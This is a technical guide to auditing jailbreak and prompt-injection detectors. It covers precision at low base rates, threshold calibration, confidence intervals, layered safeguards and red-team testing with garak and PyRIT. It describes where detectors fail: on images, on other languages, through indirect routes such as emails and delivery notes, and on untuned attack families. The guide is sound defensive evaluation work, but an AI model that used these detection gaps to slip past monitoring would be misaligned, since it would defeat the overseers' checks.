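| Base rate | Precision at 90% detection, 1% false positives | Precision at 60% detection, 0.1% false positives |
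|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 38% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 6% |

Published figures from real traffic are hard to use. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) says that detections of longer malicious payloads, which it associates with indirect prompt injection, approached 1% of observed prompts in May 2026. Check Point sells security products, and its summary gives no false-positive rate for these detections. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would produce about the same figure even if there were no attacks. Check Point also reports that detections rose roughly fivefold from March to May. A constant error rate can't explain that rise, but a change in the detector or in the mix of customers could.

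Public collections of chatbot conversations are another possible source, but they probably overstate the rate of jailbreak attempts at a company. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) notes that such attempts are typically more common on anonymous public platforms than on commercial ones. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that most of the conversations its researchers read weren't jailbreak attempts, even though the sample came from collections that include jailbreak communities.

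The best account from inside a company comes from Uber. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a system that monitors AI coding tools on employees' computers and processes more than 10,000 sessions a day. They found that leaks of passwords and other secrets were relatively common and that other kinds of attack were "exceedingly rare", but they don't give a rate.

Analysts labelled 34% of the alerts as true and 49% as false. The other 17% were true but not malicious, mostly because Uber's own security testers had caused them. Precision is therefore 34% or 51%, depending on whether the non-malicious alerts count as correct. An auditor should decide this before she calculates anything, because her own test attacks will appear in the same log.

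With so little published evidence, the auditor should report precision at several plausible base rates rather than rely on one rate taken from another source. She can narrow the range once she has labelled some of the company's own traffic.

### Why AUROC can mislead

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless message. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC is convenient for researchers because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a company has to pick a threshold and accept the errors the detector makes at that threshold.

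Suppose a detector scores 95% of harmless messages below every attack and the other 5% above every attack. Its AUROC is 0.95. If the company can accept a false-positive rate of only 1%, it has to set the threshold among the scores of that 5%. Every attack scores below the threshold, so the detector catches none of them.

Detector B recognises half of all attacks with certainty and scores the other half as if they were ordinary messages. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches the half it recognises plus 1% of the rest, for a detection rate of 50.5%. The company should choose B, even though A has a much higher AUROC.

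Real detectors can behave this way too. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors at a target false-positive rate of 1%. On Meta's Llama-2 model, a detector with an average AUROC of 0.935 caught an average of 12.5% of attacks across twelve attack families. A simple perplexity filter had an AUROC of 0.574, not much better than guessing, and caught 17.1%.

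It is better to report the detection rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does this at 1%, 5% and 10%, because harmless prompts make up most realistic traffic. At the parcel company, a 10% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 99,900 messages a month, so its auditor would ignore that result and might also want the detection rate at 0.1%.

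### Thresholds on new traffic

To set a threshold, a company usually decides what false-positive rate it can accept and runs the detector on a set of harmless messages, called the calibration set. If C is the calibration set, s(x) is the score of message x and α is the acceptable rate, the threshold is:

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C})

Q₁₋α is the quantile that leaves a share α of the scores above it. With 200 harmless messages and α = 5%, the threshold falls between the tenth- and eleventh-highest scores, so ten messages score above it.

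The company then uses τ on messages from its customers. If B is a new set of harmless messages, the realised false-positive rate is:

FPR = (number of messages x in B with s(x) > τ) / (number of messages in B)

The realised rate should be close to α if B resembles C. But the calibration set often consists of tidy example prompts, while customers paste in tracking histories, make typos and write angry messages.

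*Beyond AUROC* measures how much this matters. It tests four detectors that read the protected model's internals, using four open chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve families of published jailbreaks. MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half harmless and half malicious. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's output would respond to small changes in its parameters. HiddenDetect looks for activation patterns related to refusal, and the fourth detector is a linear probe.

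The team set each threshold to give 5% false positives on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then measured the false-positive rate on ToxicChat, a set of prompts from real chatbot users. MTK wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model. The other detectors mostly exceeded 5% too. On WildChat, another set of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model (counting the perplexity filter as a detector) exceeded 5%.

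Some of this could be chance, since 200 prompts are too few to set a threshold precisely. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone might produce a rate of up to about 9%, but most of the results were higher. They also calibrated MTK on an equally small set of real prompts and got a lower false-positive rate than with Dolly, so the kind of prompt mattered as well as the number.

Resetting the thresholds using real prompts brought MTK's false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but lowered its detection rate. On Llama-2, the share of attacks it caught fell from 96.5% with the Dolly threshold to 57.0%. The Dolly threshold would have wrongly flagged 23.6% of real users' harmless prompts. A supplier that calibrates on tidy prompts can therefore report a high detection rate and a low false-positive rate that its customers won't get at the same time.

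The averages also hid large gaps. One attack family, SAA, adds a computed string to a harmful request. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for this family but caught only 0.2% of its attacks at the 5% setting. On Llama-2, it caught 11.4%, then 100% when the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, a jump similar to the one for the invented Detector A. An auditor who tests only one threshold could miss such a jump, so she should also test a few nearby.

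At the 1% setting, none of the four detectors caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average on any model. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks at that setting.

The team then tried to improve detection of SAA attacks by replacing 200 of MTK's stored malicious prompts with examples resembling them. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. A supplier that announces better detection of a new attack may therefore have made the detector worse at catching old ones. After an update, the auditor should repeat the tests for every family, not only the one the update targeted.

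These percentages don't apply directly to a company's detector. All four detectors tested are research detectors, some of which the team had to adapt, and the models they protected are several generations old. The attackers used published prompts and didn't tailor them to the detector, so a determined attacker would probably do better. Real customers may differ from the users of ToxicChat and WildChat. But an auditor can use the same procedure with any detector that produces a score, by setting the threshold on realistic harmless messages, measuring the false-positive rate on different harmless messages, and reporting each attack family separately.

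Several other studies support measuring false positives separately for each kind of text. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% of a harder set. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran detectors on the harmless output of agents' tools. One detector flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages, 1.2% of emails and 30.1% of tool outputs. If the parcel company connects its assistant to a refund system, auditors can't tell from the false-positive rate on customer chats how often the detector will wrongly flag the refund system's confirmations.

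The realised false-positive rate can also be lower than the target. The company in the malicious-package study used no packages that came under attack during the experiment, so its reported accuracy of 97.12% implies a false-positive rate of 2.88%, well below the researchers' 10% target. A company in that position could lower its threshold and catch more attacks.

Customers' messages also change over time, for example before Christmas. A company can run a monitor that raises an alarm when the traffic no longer resembles the calibration set. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), monitors for four safety classifiers detected 91.5% of the changes that the researchers introduced and raised false alarms in 5.6% of the comparison runs without a change. The absence of an alarm is therefore useful evidence that the threshold still fits, but the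 auditor should still measure the false-positive rate again after any big change in customers or products.

### How certain is the result?

Suppose the auditor sends 300 test attacks and the detector flags all of them. The true miss rate could still be about 1%, because a detector with a 1% miss rate would have a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of catching all 300 attacks if the tests were independent. After n such tests without a miss, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. In the example with 1,000 attacks a month, a 1% miss rate would let ten through.

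If the detector misses some of the attacks, the auditor can calculate a Wilson interval, a standard range for the true rate behind a sample. For a detector that flags a share p of n attacks, the limits are:

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

If the detector flags 90 of 100 attacks, the 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) for its detection rate runs from 83% to 94%. If it flags 900 of 1,000, the interval runs from 88% to 92%. If the company promises a detection rate of at least 85% in its control description, the larger test supports that promise, but the smaller test is inconclusive because its interval extends below 85%.

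Measuring false-positive rates takes much larger tests because the rates that matter are so low. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 harmless messages without a single false alarm. Uber's system wrongly flagged none of the 260 harmless tasks in the benchmark that Li and colleagues built. By the same calculation, its true rate on such tasks could be as high as 1.1%, which would mean over 100 false alarms a day at 10,000 harmless sessions a day. The benchmark result is therefore compatible with the analysts' labelling 49% of alerts from real sessions as false. Li and colleagues add that many of those false alerts were cautious escalations of complicated but harmless sessions.

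Splitting the results by attack family makes each sample smaller. One family in *Beyond AUROC* has only 19 prompts. On Llama-2, MTK caught 14 of them, or 74%, with a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 88%. Auditors who want to compare families should decide before testing how many attacks they need from each.

These formulas all assume that the tests are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one attack are closer to a single test, because a detector that recognises one will probably recognise most of them. The published SAA prompts had this problem, since all 500 shared the same underlying request. Tehabsim and colleagues built another set with 850 different requests to check that their result wasn't specific to the first set. The intervals also do not cover attack families that the auditor left out, however many prompts she sends.

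### From a missed prompt to actual harm

A prompt that gets past the detector doesn't necessarily do any damage. To find out how much protection the whole system provides, the auditor has to follow each test attack to its end. Suppose she sends the parcel company's assistant 1,000 attacks that ask for unauthorised refunds:

1. The detector flags 800 prompts and misses 200, so the input miss rate is 20%.
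2. The model refuses 150 of the 200 and goes along with 50.
3. The output filter catches 20 of those 50 replies.
4. The other 30 reach the attacker. In 18 of these cases, the assistant promises a refund but its tool permissions stop the payment. In the remaining 12, the company pays.

The attack success rate is 3% if a forbidden reply counts as success, and 1.2% if only a payment counts. Zhang and colleagues use the first definition, counting an attack as successful only if a judge finds the system's final response harmful. The auditor should report both rates for an agent that can spend money.

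Multiplying the rates in the example gives the right answer, since 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.03. This works because each rate describes only the attacks that got past the layer before it. Rates from separate tests of each layer can't be multiplied in this way if the layers tend to fail on the same prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for two layers that read the same prompt:

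share that both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. In the earlier example, where each layer misses one attack in five, both layers miss 4% of attacks if ρ is 0, 12% if ρ is 0.5, and 20% if ρ is 1.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked real combinations of safeguards around Vicuna, an older and weakly protected model. Without any safeguard, 74% of the attacks succeeded. With any one of six safeguards, 65% to 75% did, and with all six together, 57% did. Multiplying the six individual rates would predict only 14%, which is far too low partly because each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying counts them six times. Alotaibi and Ahmed made a more careful estimate by counting the harmful requests that had got past all six safeguards in separate tests, which gave 47%.

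A seventh safeguard, a guard language model, cut the success rate to 3% on its own, and all seven together cut it to 2%. Nearly all of the protection came from that one layer, so a count of seven controls would have badly misled an auditor.

Testing safeguards separately can also understate how many harmless prompts the whole system will refuse. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused in at least one test. The assembled system refused 83, including 23 that had not been refused in any of those tests. The test prompts resemble harmful requests, so the rate would be lower for ordinary customers, but a company that had tested only the individual safeguards would probably still see more refusals than it expected.

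Even if each detector has a low false positive rate, using several together can block more legitimate emails. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), the organisers of a prompt injection contest rechecked four detectors, each of which they had set for at most 5% false positives. On 1,000 real workplace emails, the individual rates were 0%, 4.0%, 5.0% and 5.7%. Blocking any email that at least one detector flags would give a combined false positive rate between 5.7%, if the errors overlap completely, and 14.7%, if they don't overlap at all. The organisers considered the actual combined rate too high for real use without further calibration.

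An output check may also add less than a company expects. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared how many attacks several guardrails caught when they checked only the prompt and when they could flag either the prompt or the reply. On one model, checking the reply as well raised the share of attacks caught by OpenAI's moderation filter from 39.5% to 39.6%, and by Llama Guard 4 from 67.6% to 72.0%. As in Unit 42's comparison, the model may have refused many of the missed prompts, so the auditor should judge an output check only on the forbidden replies that reached it.

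On another model, Llama Guard 4's combined figure was 69.1%, lower than the 69.4% for prompts alone. Under Chang and colleagues' definition, this shouldn't be possible within a single run. The difference is tiny, but it is a good reason for an auditor to keep the result of each test as well as the totals.

She also needs to check the grader, the person or model that decides whether a reply was harmful. Testers often use an LLM as the grader. Alotaibi and Ahmed sent theirs the same requests twice and got a different verdict on 4.7% of them. It also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 replies, most of them from attacks that had worked. Counting the unjudged replies as failed attacks would have lowered the success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most safeguards.

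Graders can undercount or overcount harmful replies. For Alotaibi and Ahmed, a person labelled 618 of the harder replies and found 494 successful attacks, while the graders had found 402. In a check done for *Beyond AUROC*, only 3 of 40 replies that an automated grader had called harmful contained help that someone could act on. The auditor should therefore have a person label a sample of replies from every audit, including some that the grader scored with high confidence.

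### Delay, gaps in coverage and time to respond

An agent may call several tools for one task, and a single false alarm can stop the whole task. In Liu's tests, one detector flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs, which would have stopped 59.8% of the tasks. For an agent, the auditor should report the share of harmless tasks that the detector would stop, because users notice when a task stops.

Average delay can also mislead. Uber's system took 18.5 seconds on average in two benchmarks, but the slowest 5% of cases took more than 37.9 seconds in one and more than 47.3 in the other. Such delays matter little if the system reviews sessions afterwards, but customers waiting for an answer would notice them. An auditor should ask for the median and the 95th percentile (the delay that only one message in twenty exceeds), both measured during a busy hour.

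The auditor should also calculate what share of messages the detector scanned in full, separately for each type of input, since outages and other gaps may affect only one type. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), two text-only guards received requests as images and blocked none of the 100 harmful requests or 200 harmless ones, although both could tell harmful from harmless requests sent as text.

The harmless requests in that test helped show whether the detector was receiving the input. A detector that blocks no attacks might just be a poor one, but a detector that gives the same answer to every request has probably not received the input. If the parcel company's customers can upload photos of damaged parcels, a text-only detector will miss an instruction written on the box.

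The audit should measure detection separately for each language. One of the families in *Beyond AUROC* consists of requests in Zulu. At the 5% setting, MTK caught 75.2% of these on Llama-3 but only 3.4% on Llama-2. If the parcel company's detector catches 90% of attacks in English, which makes up nine-tenths of its traffic, and 30% in Polish, which makes up the rest, the weighted average is 84%, but an attacker can choose to write in Polish. The auditor should report the worst result among the languages the assistant answers, alongside the average.

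Finally, an alert is useful only if somebody acts on it in time. Uber's system collects data from employees' computers once an hour, and Li and colleagues found that leaked passwords had often left the company before the system detected them. It also produced more of these alerts than people could review. So Uber added a simple filter that checks prompts before they are sent. Of the 212 items the filter flagged, 206 were passwords or other secrets, a precision of 97.2%. Precision doesn't measure how many secrets the filter missed.

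To measure the response, the auditor can compare when the attack happened, when the alert was raised, when an analyst opened it and when the company stopped the damage. Delays between these events have different causes. A late alert suggests a technical fault or a slow schedule, while an alert left unread for two days suggests too many alerts or too few analysts.

### The list of metrics

The company and the auditor should agree on the definitions and any targets before testing begins. Otherwise, they may be tempted to choose the most flattering ones afterwards.

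| Metric | How to calculate it | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Flagged test attacks / all test attacks | At the live threshold and a few nearby ones, by attack family and language, with intervals |
| Realised false-positive rate | Flagged harmless messages / all harmless messages | By type of text, on messages not used to set the threshold |
| Precision | Flagged attacks / all flagged messages | At several plausible base rates |
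| Review workload | Alerts × minutes per alert | For an average month and the busiest week |
| Harmless tasks stopped | Harmless tasks with at least one false alarm / all harmless tasks | For each agent |
| Success rate of each layer | Attacks stopped by the layer / attacks that reached it and still needed stopping | Separately for the detector, the model and the output filter |
| End-to-end attack success | Attacks with a forbidden result / all test attacks | With the detector on and off; separate figures for forbidden replies and actual losses |
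| Grader error | Verdicts that a person disagrees with / verdicts checked | Separately for missed harm and false claims of harm |
| Coverage | Messages scanned in full / messages received | By route and type of input, including outages |
| Added delay | Response time with the detector − response time without it | Median and 95th percentile, in busy hours |
| Time to respond | Time of containment − time of attack | Median and slowest cases, split into detection, review and action |

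## How is the audit carried out?

The audit has eight steps, although an unexpected result may send the auditor back to an earlier one:

1. List the AI systems and the routes by which text reaches them.
2. Write down who might attack each route and what they could gain.
3. Check that each route passes through a detector.
4. Build a test set of attacks and harmless inputs.
5. Run it against the deployed configuration.
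6. Examine the responses and the logs, including traffic the detector didn't flag.
7. Report the results.
8. Retest after fixes and later changes.

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* recommends a similar order for security tests of AI systems in general.

### Systems, routes and attackers

Employees may not know about every AI system in their company, so the auditor also goes through suppliers' invoices and searches the company's code for calls to model services. She then traces the text in each system back to the people who can write it. Part of her list for the parcel company might look like this:

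| Route | Who can write the text | What they could gain | Does a detector scan it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website chat | Any customer | Unauthorised refunds | Yes |
| Emailed complaints, which an assistant summarises for employees | Anyone with the email address | Other customers' data | No; the software doesn't mark the email as a document |
| Photos of damaged parcels | Any customer | Unauthorised refunds | No; the detector reads only text |
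| Delivery notes, which the assistant looks up with a tool | Drivers and subcontractors | Cover for a lost parcel | Yes |
| CVs | Job applicants | An interview | Yes, but the log has no document ID |

To fill in the last column, she takes a message that the detector reliably flags in the chat, sends it through every other route, and looks for the matching log entry. For documents, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends using the real upload process and confirming that the assistant retrieves the document before testing whether the model follows the instructions in it. If the document never reached the model, a failed attack doesn't show that the safeguards work.

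The list of attackers affects how the auditor tests. A customer can try dozens of messages in an evening and learn from each reply, while a job applicant usually submits one CV and never sees its score. OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers know the published attacks. An attack through the chat is therefore likely, while an indirect attack also depends on whether the attacker can get text into the right document.

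The auditor should also check that the assistant does its ordinary work. If a fault stops it from issuing any refunds at all, it will resist every refund attack in the test set.

### Building the test set

Most of the test set should be harmless, because measuring a low false-positive rate takes thousands of harmless messages. For the parcel company, the auditor might use 3,000 ordinary messages, 500 hard negatives and 1,000 attacks from ten families.

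The ordinary messages should be a random sample of the company's own recent traffic, excluding any messages that engineers used to set the threshold. A sample of 3,000 will probably contain a few real attacks, so reviewers have to read the sample and remove the attacks. They shouldn't see the detector's results while they do this, because if they removed every message the detector had flagged, its measured false-positive rate would be zero.

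Hard negatives should come from the company's own work too. At the parcel company, for example, an employee might paste in a phishing email to ask if it's genuine. Past false alarms are easy to collect, but the current detector got all of them wrong, so testing on them would make it look worse than a competitor. The auditor can avoid this by collecting some hard negatives from channels without a detector, such as old support emails.

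An audit needs ordinary messages as well as hard negatives, because detectors also wrongly flag messages that look nothing like attacks. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports a check of eight false positives chosen at random from 143. Four were ordinary requests, including one for a company's customer-service number and one about repairing a cracked pipe.

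The auditor needs attack families that nobody used to train or tune the detector. Holding back some examples from a collection and training on the rest isn't enough. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 18 public datasets. A probe on one Llama model had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it.

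This happens partly because many datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. A probe can then score well by recognising the dataset, for example by its email formatting, without learning much about attacks. An auditor could recreate this problem by mixing tidy attacks from a public collection with her company's untidy chat messages. To avoid this, she should rewrite the attacks to match real customer messages in length, formatting and typing errors.

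Liu found that PIGuard, a detector for AI agents, caught 95.1% of the attacks in one benchmark and 2.1% in another, with false positives at 1%. Its training data included 1,116 inputs from the first benchmark. The test excluded the attack texts from those inputs but placed different ones in the same kinds of emails, tables and code. In a third test, PIGuard did no better on attacks whose wording it had seen in training (52.1%) than on unfamiliar ones (55.8%), because the surrounding text was new. The auditor should therefore keep whole sources out of tuning, not just individual prompts.

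The auditor can check for overlap by searching the detector's training data for her test attacks, ignoring differences in spacing and capital letters. A match shows that the test is contaminated, but the absence of matches doesn't show that it's clean, because the search finds only exact copies. If the supplier won't share the training data, she can write new attacks after the detector's release. These can't be in its training data, although they may resemble something that is.

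The test set needs both attacks and harmless messages in every language the assistant answers, since a detector could catch every Polish attack by flagging all Polish messages. A fluent speaker should check any translations, because a badly translated attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the detector.

Documents and tool results need their own test inputs. Liu's method for tool results would suit the parcel company well:

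1. Take a set of ordinary tasks and run their tool calls in a clean test copy of the system. The results are harmless, because nobody has put an attack in the data.
2. Insert an attack where an outsider could write, such as a delivery note, and run the same calls again.
3. Label a result as an attack if it differs from the clean version.

A simple text search for the inserted attack would mislabel some results, because software often changes line breaks when it formats data. Comparing the two runs requires everything else to stay the same, so a result that includes the current time, for example, would need special treatment.

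### Agreeing on the labels

The auditor needs a written rule for what counts as an attack before anyone starts labelling. HiddenLayer's *Evaluating Prompt Injection Datasets* notes that collections often mix jailbreaks with prompt injections, although the harm from an injection depends more on the application than the harm from a jailbreak does. At the parcel company, a customer who angrily demands a refund he isn't entitled to is not attacking the assistant. If he tells the assistant that its refund limit has been abolished, the rule might count this as an attack, whether or not he gets the money.

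At least two people, and preferably three, should label each doubtful message without seeing each other's answers. The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure of agreement when attacks are rare. Two people who each picked 1% of messages at random and called them attacks would agree on 98% of all messages. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

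Alpha equals 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when labels agree no more than chance would predict. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses a collection of 400 prompts and replies in which three people labelled each attack as failed, partly successful or successful. Their alpha was 0.823, and a majority vote settled the disagreements. Three people choosing among three labels can each pick a different one, so the auditor should decide in advance who breaks a tie. A low alpha usually means the labelling rule is unclear, and it's better to rewrite the rule than to outvote the people who read it differently.

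The replies need labels too. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a reply counted as a successful jailbreak only if it complied, served the attacker's original goal and, for technical requests, was specific enough for an expert to assess. The researchers compared an automated judge with human labels on 600 examples, then rechecked every disagreement without seeing the earlier labels. The judge still missed 33% of the successful biology jailbreaks and 11.4% of the cyber ones. Rechecking only the disagreements can't find replies that both the person and the judge mislabeled, so an auditor should also recheck a few of the labels on which they agreed.

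### Running the attacks

The auditor should submit attacks where a real attacker would, such as through the chat window or the complaints inbox. Sending them straight to the model would bypass the detector. She should keep the model version, system prompt, tools, permissions and detector threshold the same as in daily use, and record them all.

The surest way to test the deployed configuration is to use the live system, but a successful attack could pay out real money or expose a real customer's data. The parcel company can create test accounts with fictional customers and connect them to a dummy payment service. If the auditor has to use a separate copy instead, she should compare its settings with the live ones before testing.

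One manager should know the test dates and account names, so that the company can stop the test if something goes wrong. The analysts who read the alerts shouldn't know, because the auditor also wants to see how quickly they respond. Afterwards, the auditor labels the test traffic in the logs so that nobody mistakes it for real attacks.

Because a model's output is partly random, each attack needs several runs. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in three tries and a 64% chance in twenty. A customer can easily try twenty times, so the auditor should report the success rate rather than a pass or fail.

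### What garak and PyRIT automate

Scanners can send thousands of attacks without anyone typing them. Two of the best-known free ones are garak, which NVIDIA supports, and Microsoft's PyRIT.

Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) compare their tool, garak, to a network scanner. Each garak probe sends prompts aimed at one type of weakness, such as prompt injection. Optional "buffs" vary the prompts, for example by paraphrasing them. Other components then check the replies for signs of failure, using keywords or trained classifiers. Garak records the prompt, reply and result of each attempt, and can group the results by OWASP Top 10 category.

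In garak, the components that check the replies for signs that the target has failed are also called detectors, which could confuse a reader of the audit report. They are separate from the jailbreak detector under test. If the company's detector blocks an attack, garak receives a harmless stock reply and records that the attack failed, just as it would if the model had refused. To tell a block from a refusal, the auditor has to match garak's records with the company's logs, ideally by request ID.

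*PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) is more of a construction kit, with components that supply prompts, convert them into other forms or languages, send them to a target and score the replies. An "orchestrator" combines these components and can use a second LLM to conduct an attack over several turns. As well as chat windows, PyRIT can test indirect routes to the model by sending an email or adding text to a website that the model may read. It stores each prompt before and after conversion, which helps the auditor work out what the detector received.

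According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), automation helps Microsoft's red team cover more kinds of attack and estimate how often a failure occurs. However, neither scanner has a built-in test for the parcel company's €50 refund limit, so somebody has to write attacks on that limit and a check for whether money moved.

Derczynski and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Keyword checks detect only known signs of failure, and a fixed sequence of prompts covers only a small part of what an attacker might type. Suppliers can also train on the standard prompts, because these are public. A clean garak report is good evidence only that the system resists well-known attacks.

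### Why a detector can't grade its own test

Test attacks show how the detector handles attacks that the auditor thought of. To learn about real attackers, she has to examine the company's traffic, where the prompts are not labelled. If she uses the detector's own verdicts as labels, every attack it missed will count as harmless.

In the million-prompt example, the detector flagged 10,890 prompts in a month, and 900 of these were attacks. If analysts read only the flagged prompts, every attack they find will be one the detector caught, so its detection rate will appear to be 100%, as it would if the detector had caught only nine attacks.

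Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy for prostate cancer only if a man's PSA blood test result is above a cut-off, so they know little about how many men below the cut-off have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that verifying only the positive results makes a test look more sensitive than it is. Statistical corrections exist, but *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* found in simulations that they are unreliable when a study has few false negatives.

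Labels can also depend too much on the detector under test in ways that are harder to spot. A company might build its test set from past incidents, most of which came to light because that detector raised an alert. Or it might label the traffic with a second detector that was trained on similar data and misses the same attacks.

### Finding missed attacks in the logs

The parcel company believes its detector catches 90% of attacks because it did so in the supplier's test. The detector caught 900 attacks, so if that rate is right, about 100 got through. To check, the auditor randomly samples 3,000 of the 989,110 unflagged prompts. People read them without seeing the scores and find 3 attacks.

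That is 0.1% of the sample, which suggests that about 990 attacks got past the detector during the month. The company therefore received about 1,890 attacks, not 1,000, and the detector caught 900 of them, or 48%.

This estimate depends on only three attacks, so it's very uncertain. The 95% range for the number of missed attacks runs from about 200 to 2,900, which puts the detection rate between roughly 24% and 82%. The result is still strong evidence against the claimed 90%, because if only 100 attacks had got through, a sample of this size would contain three or more of them about 0.4% of the time.

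A careless report could make the result sound much more precise by quoting the usual "margin of error" for a random sample of 3,000, which is about 2 percentage points. The range for the detection rate here is 58 points wide. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticises suppliers of legal search software for quoting a sample's margin of error as if it applied to recall, the share of relevant documents found.

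If the readers had found no attacks, the estimated detection rate would have been 100%, but the true rate could have been as low as about 48%. Webber warns in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) that this gives people who evaluate their own work a perverse incentive to take small samples, which are less likely to turn up a miss. The company should agree on the sample size before anyone starts reading.

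Larger random samples make the estimate more precise, but slowly. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020) show in *Needle in a Haystack* that the number of labels needed for a given precision is inversely proportional to how common the rare class is. By their formula, measuring a detection rate near 48% to within 5 points would take about 200,000 labels from the month's traffic.

A cheaper method is to read more of the prompts that scored just below the threshold. If the detector is any good, missed attacks should be more common there. Suppose 49,110 of the unflagged prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.5, and the other 940,000 scored below 0.1. The auditor splits her 3,000 labels between the two bands:

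| Score | Unflagged prompts | Prompts read | Attacks found | Estimated missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 49,110 | 1,000 | 18 | 884 |
| Below 0.1 | 940,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

Each prompt she reads in the upper band represents about 49 prompts, so the 18 attacks represent 884. The estimated detection rate is 900 / 1,784, or 50%. A gamma approximation for weighted counts gives a narrower 95% range of about 26% to 63%.

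Almost all of the improvement is at the top of the range. Each prompt she reads in the lower band represents 470 others, so finding a single attack there would have cut the estimated detection rate to 40%. She can't skip this band, because a detector may give very low scores to a kind of attack it doesn't recognise.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a bigger gain for a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages, where sampling equally from ten score bands reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. But most of the wage paragraphs scored above 0.9 and very few scored below 0.6. An auditor can't assume attacks will be as easy to separate, especially when attackers try to look harmless.

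Pinterest uses a more flexible version to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item a chance of selection that rises with its risk score and its number of views. They add a small constant so that even the lowest-scoring items have a chance. The score affects only which items they label, never the labels themselves. For the parcel company, the equivalent estimate is:

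missed attacks = (1/n) × Σᵢ yᵢ / pᵢ

Here n is the number of draws, yᵢ is 1 if the prompt in draw i is an attack and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability of picking that prompt in any one draw. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for picking high-scoring prompts more often.

Labelling mistakes can ruin any of these estimates. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of the apparent violations are false. In the random sample of 3,000 prompts, the same error rate would cause about three harmless prompts to be labelled as attacks, which could explain all three attacks the auditor found. She should have two more people check every attack in the sample, which would take little time.

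LLMs can do some of the reading. Dobi and colleagues report that LLM labelling cut Pinterest's costs by more than a factor of ten, with regular checks against expert labels. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a way to combine LLM labels with a limited number of human ones, giving a confidence interval that stays valid whenever the auditor stops. On a set of news headlines, the method needed 616 human labels to reach a given precision, compared with 742 for the best alternative. However, 55% of those headlines were misinformation, so the savings may be quite different when only one prompt in a thousand is an attack.

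### Detectors run by a supplier

The audit is harder when a supplier runs the detector. Liu excluded commercial detectors from the study because they are closed. Even among the detectors Liu could test, only two had enough published training data to check for overlap.

If a supplier returns only "blocked" or "allowed", the auditor has no scores to test other thresholds or find near misses. She can run her own detector over the unflagged prompts to choose which ones to read, but she should use its scores only to pick the sample, as at Pinterest. Netskope complains that model providers leave no record of what they blocked. Without that record, the company can't tell whether a user gave up or kept trying until an attack worked.

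Suppliers may also update a detector without telling anyone. The company can catch many such changes by sending the same 200 prompts every day and comparing the verdicts. If ten verdicts change overnight and the company hasn't changed anything, the supplier probably updated the detector. These prompts aren't useful for measuring the detection rate, because the supplier receives them daily and may eventually train on them.

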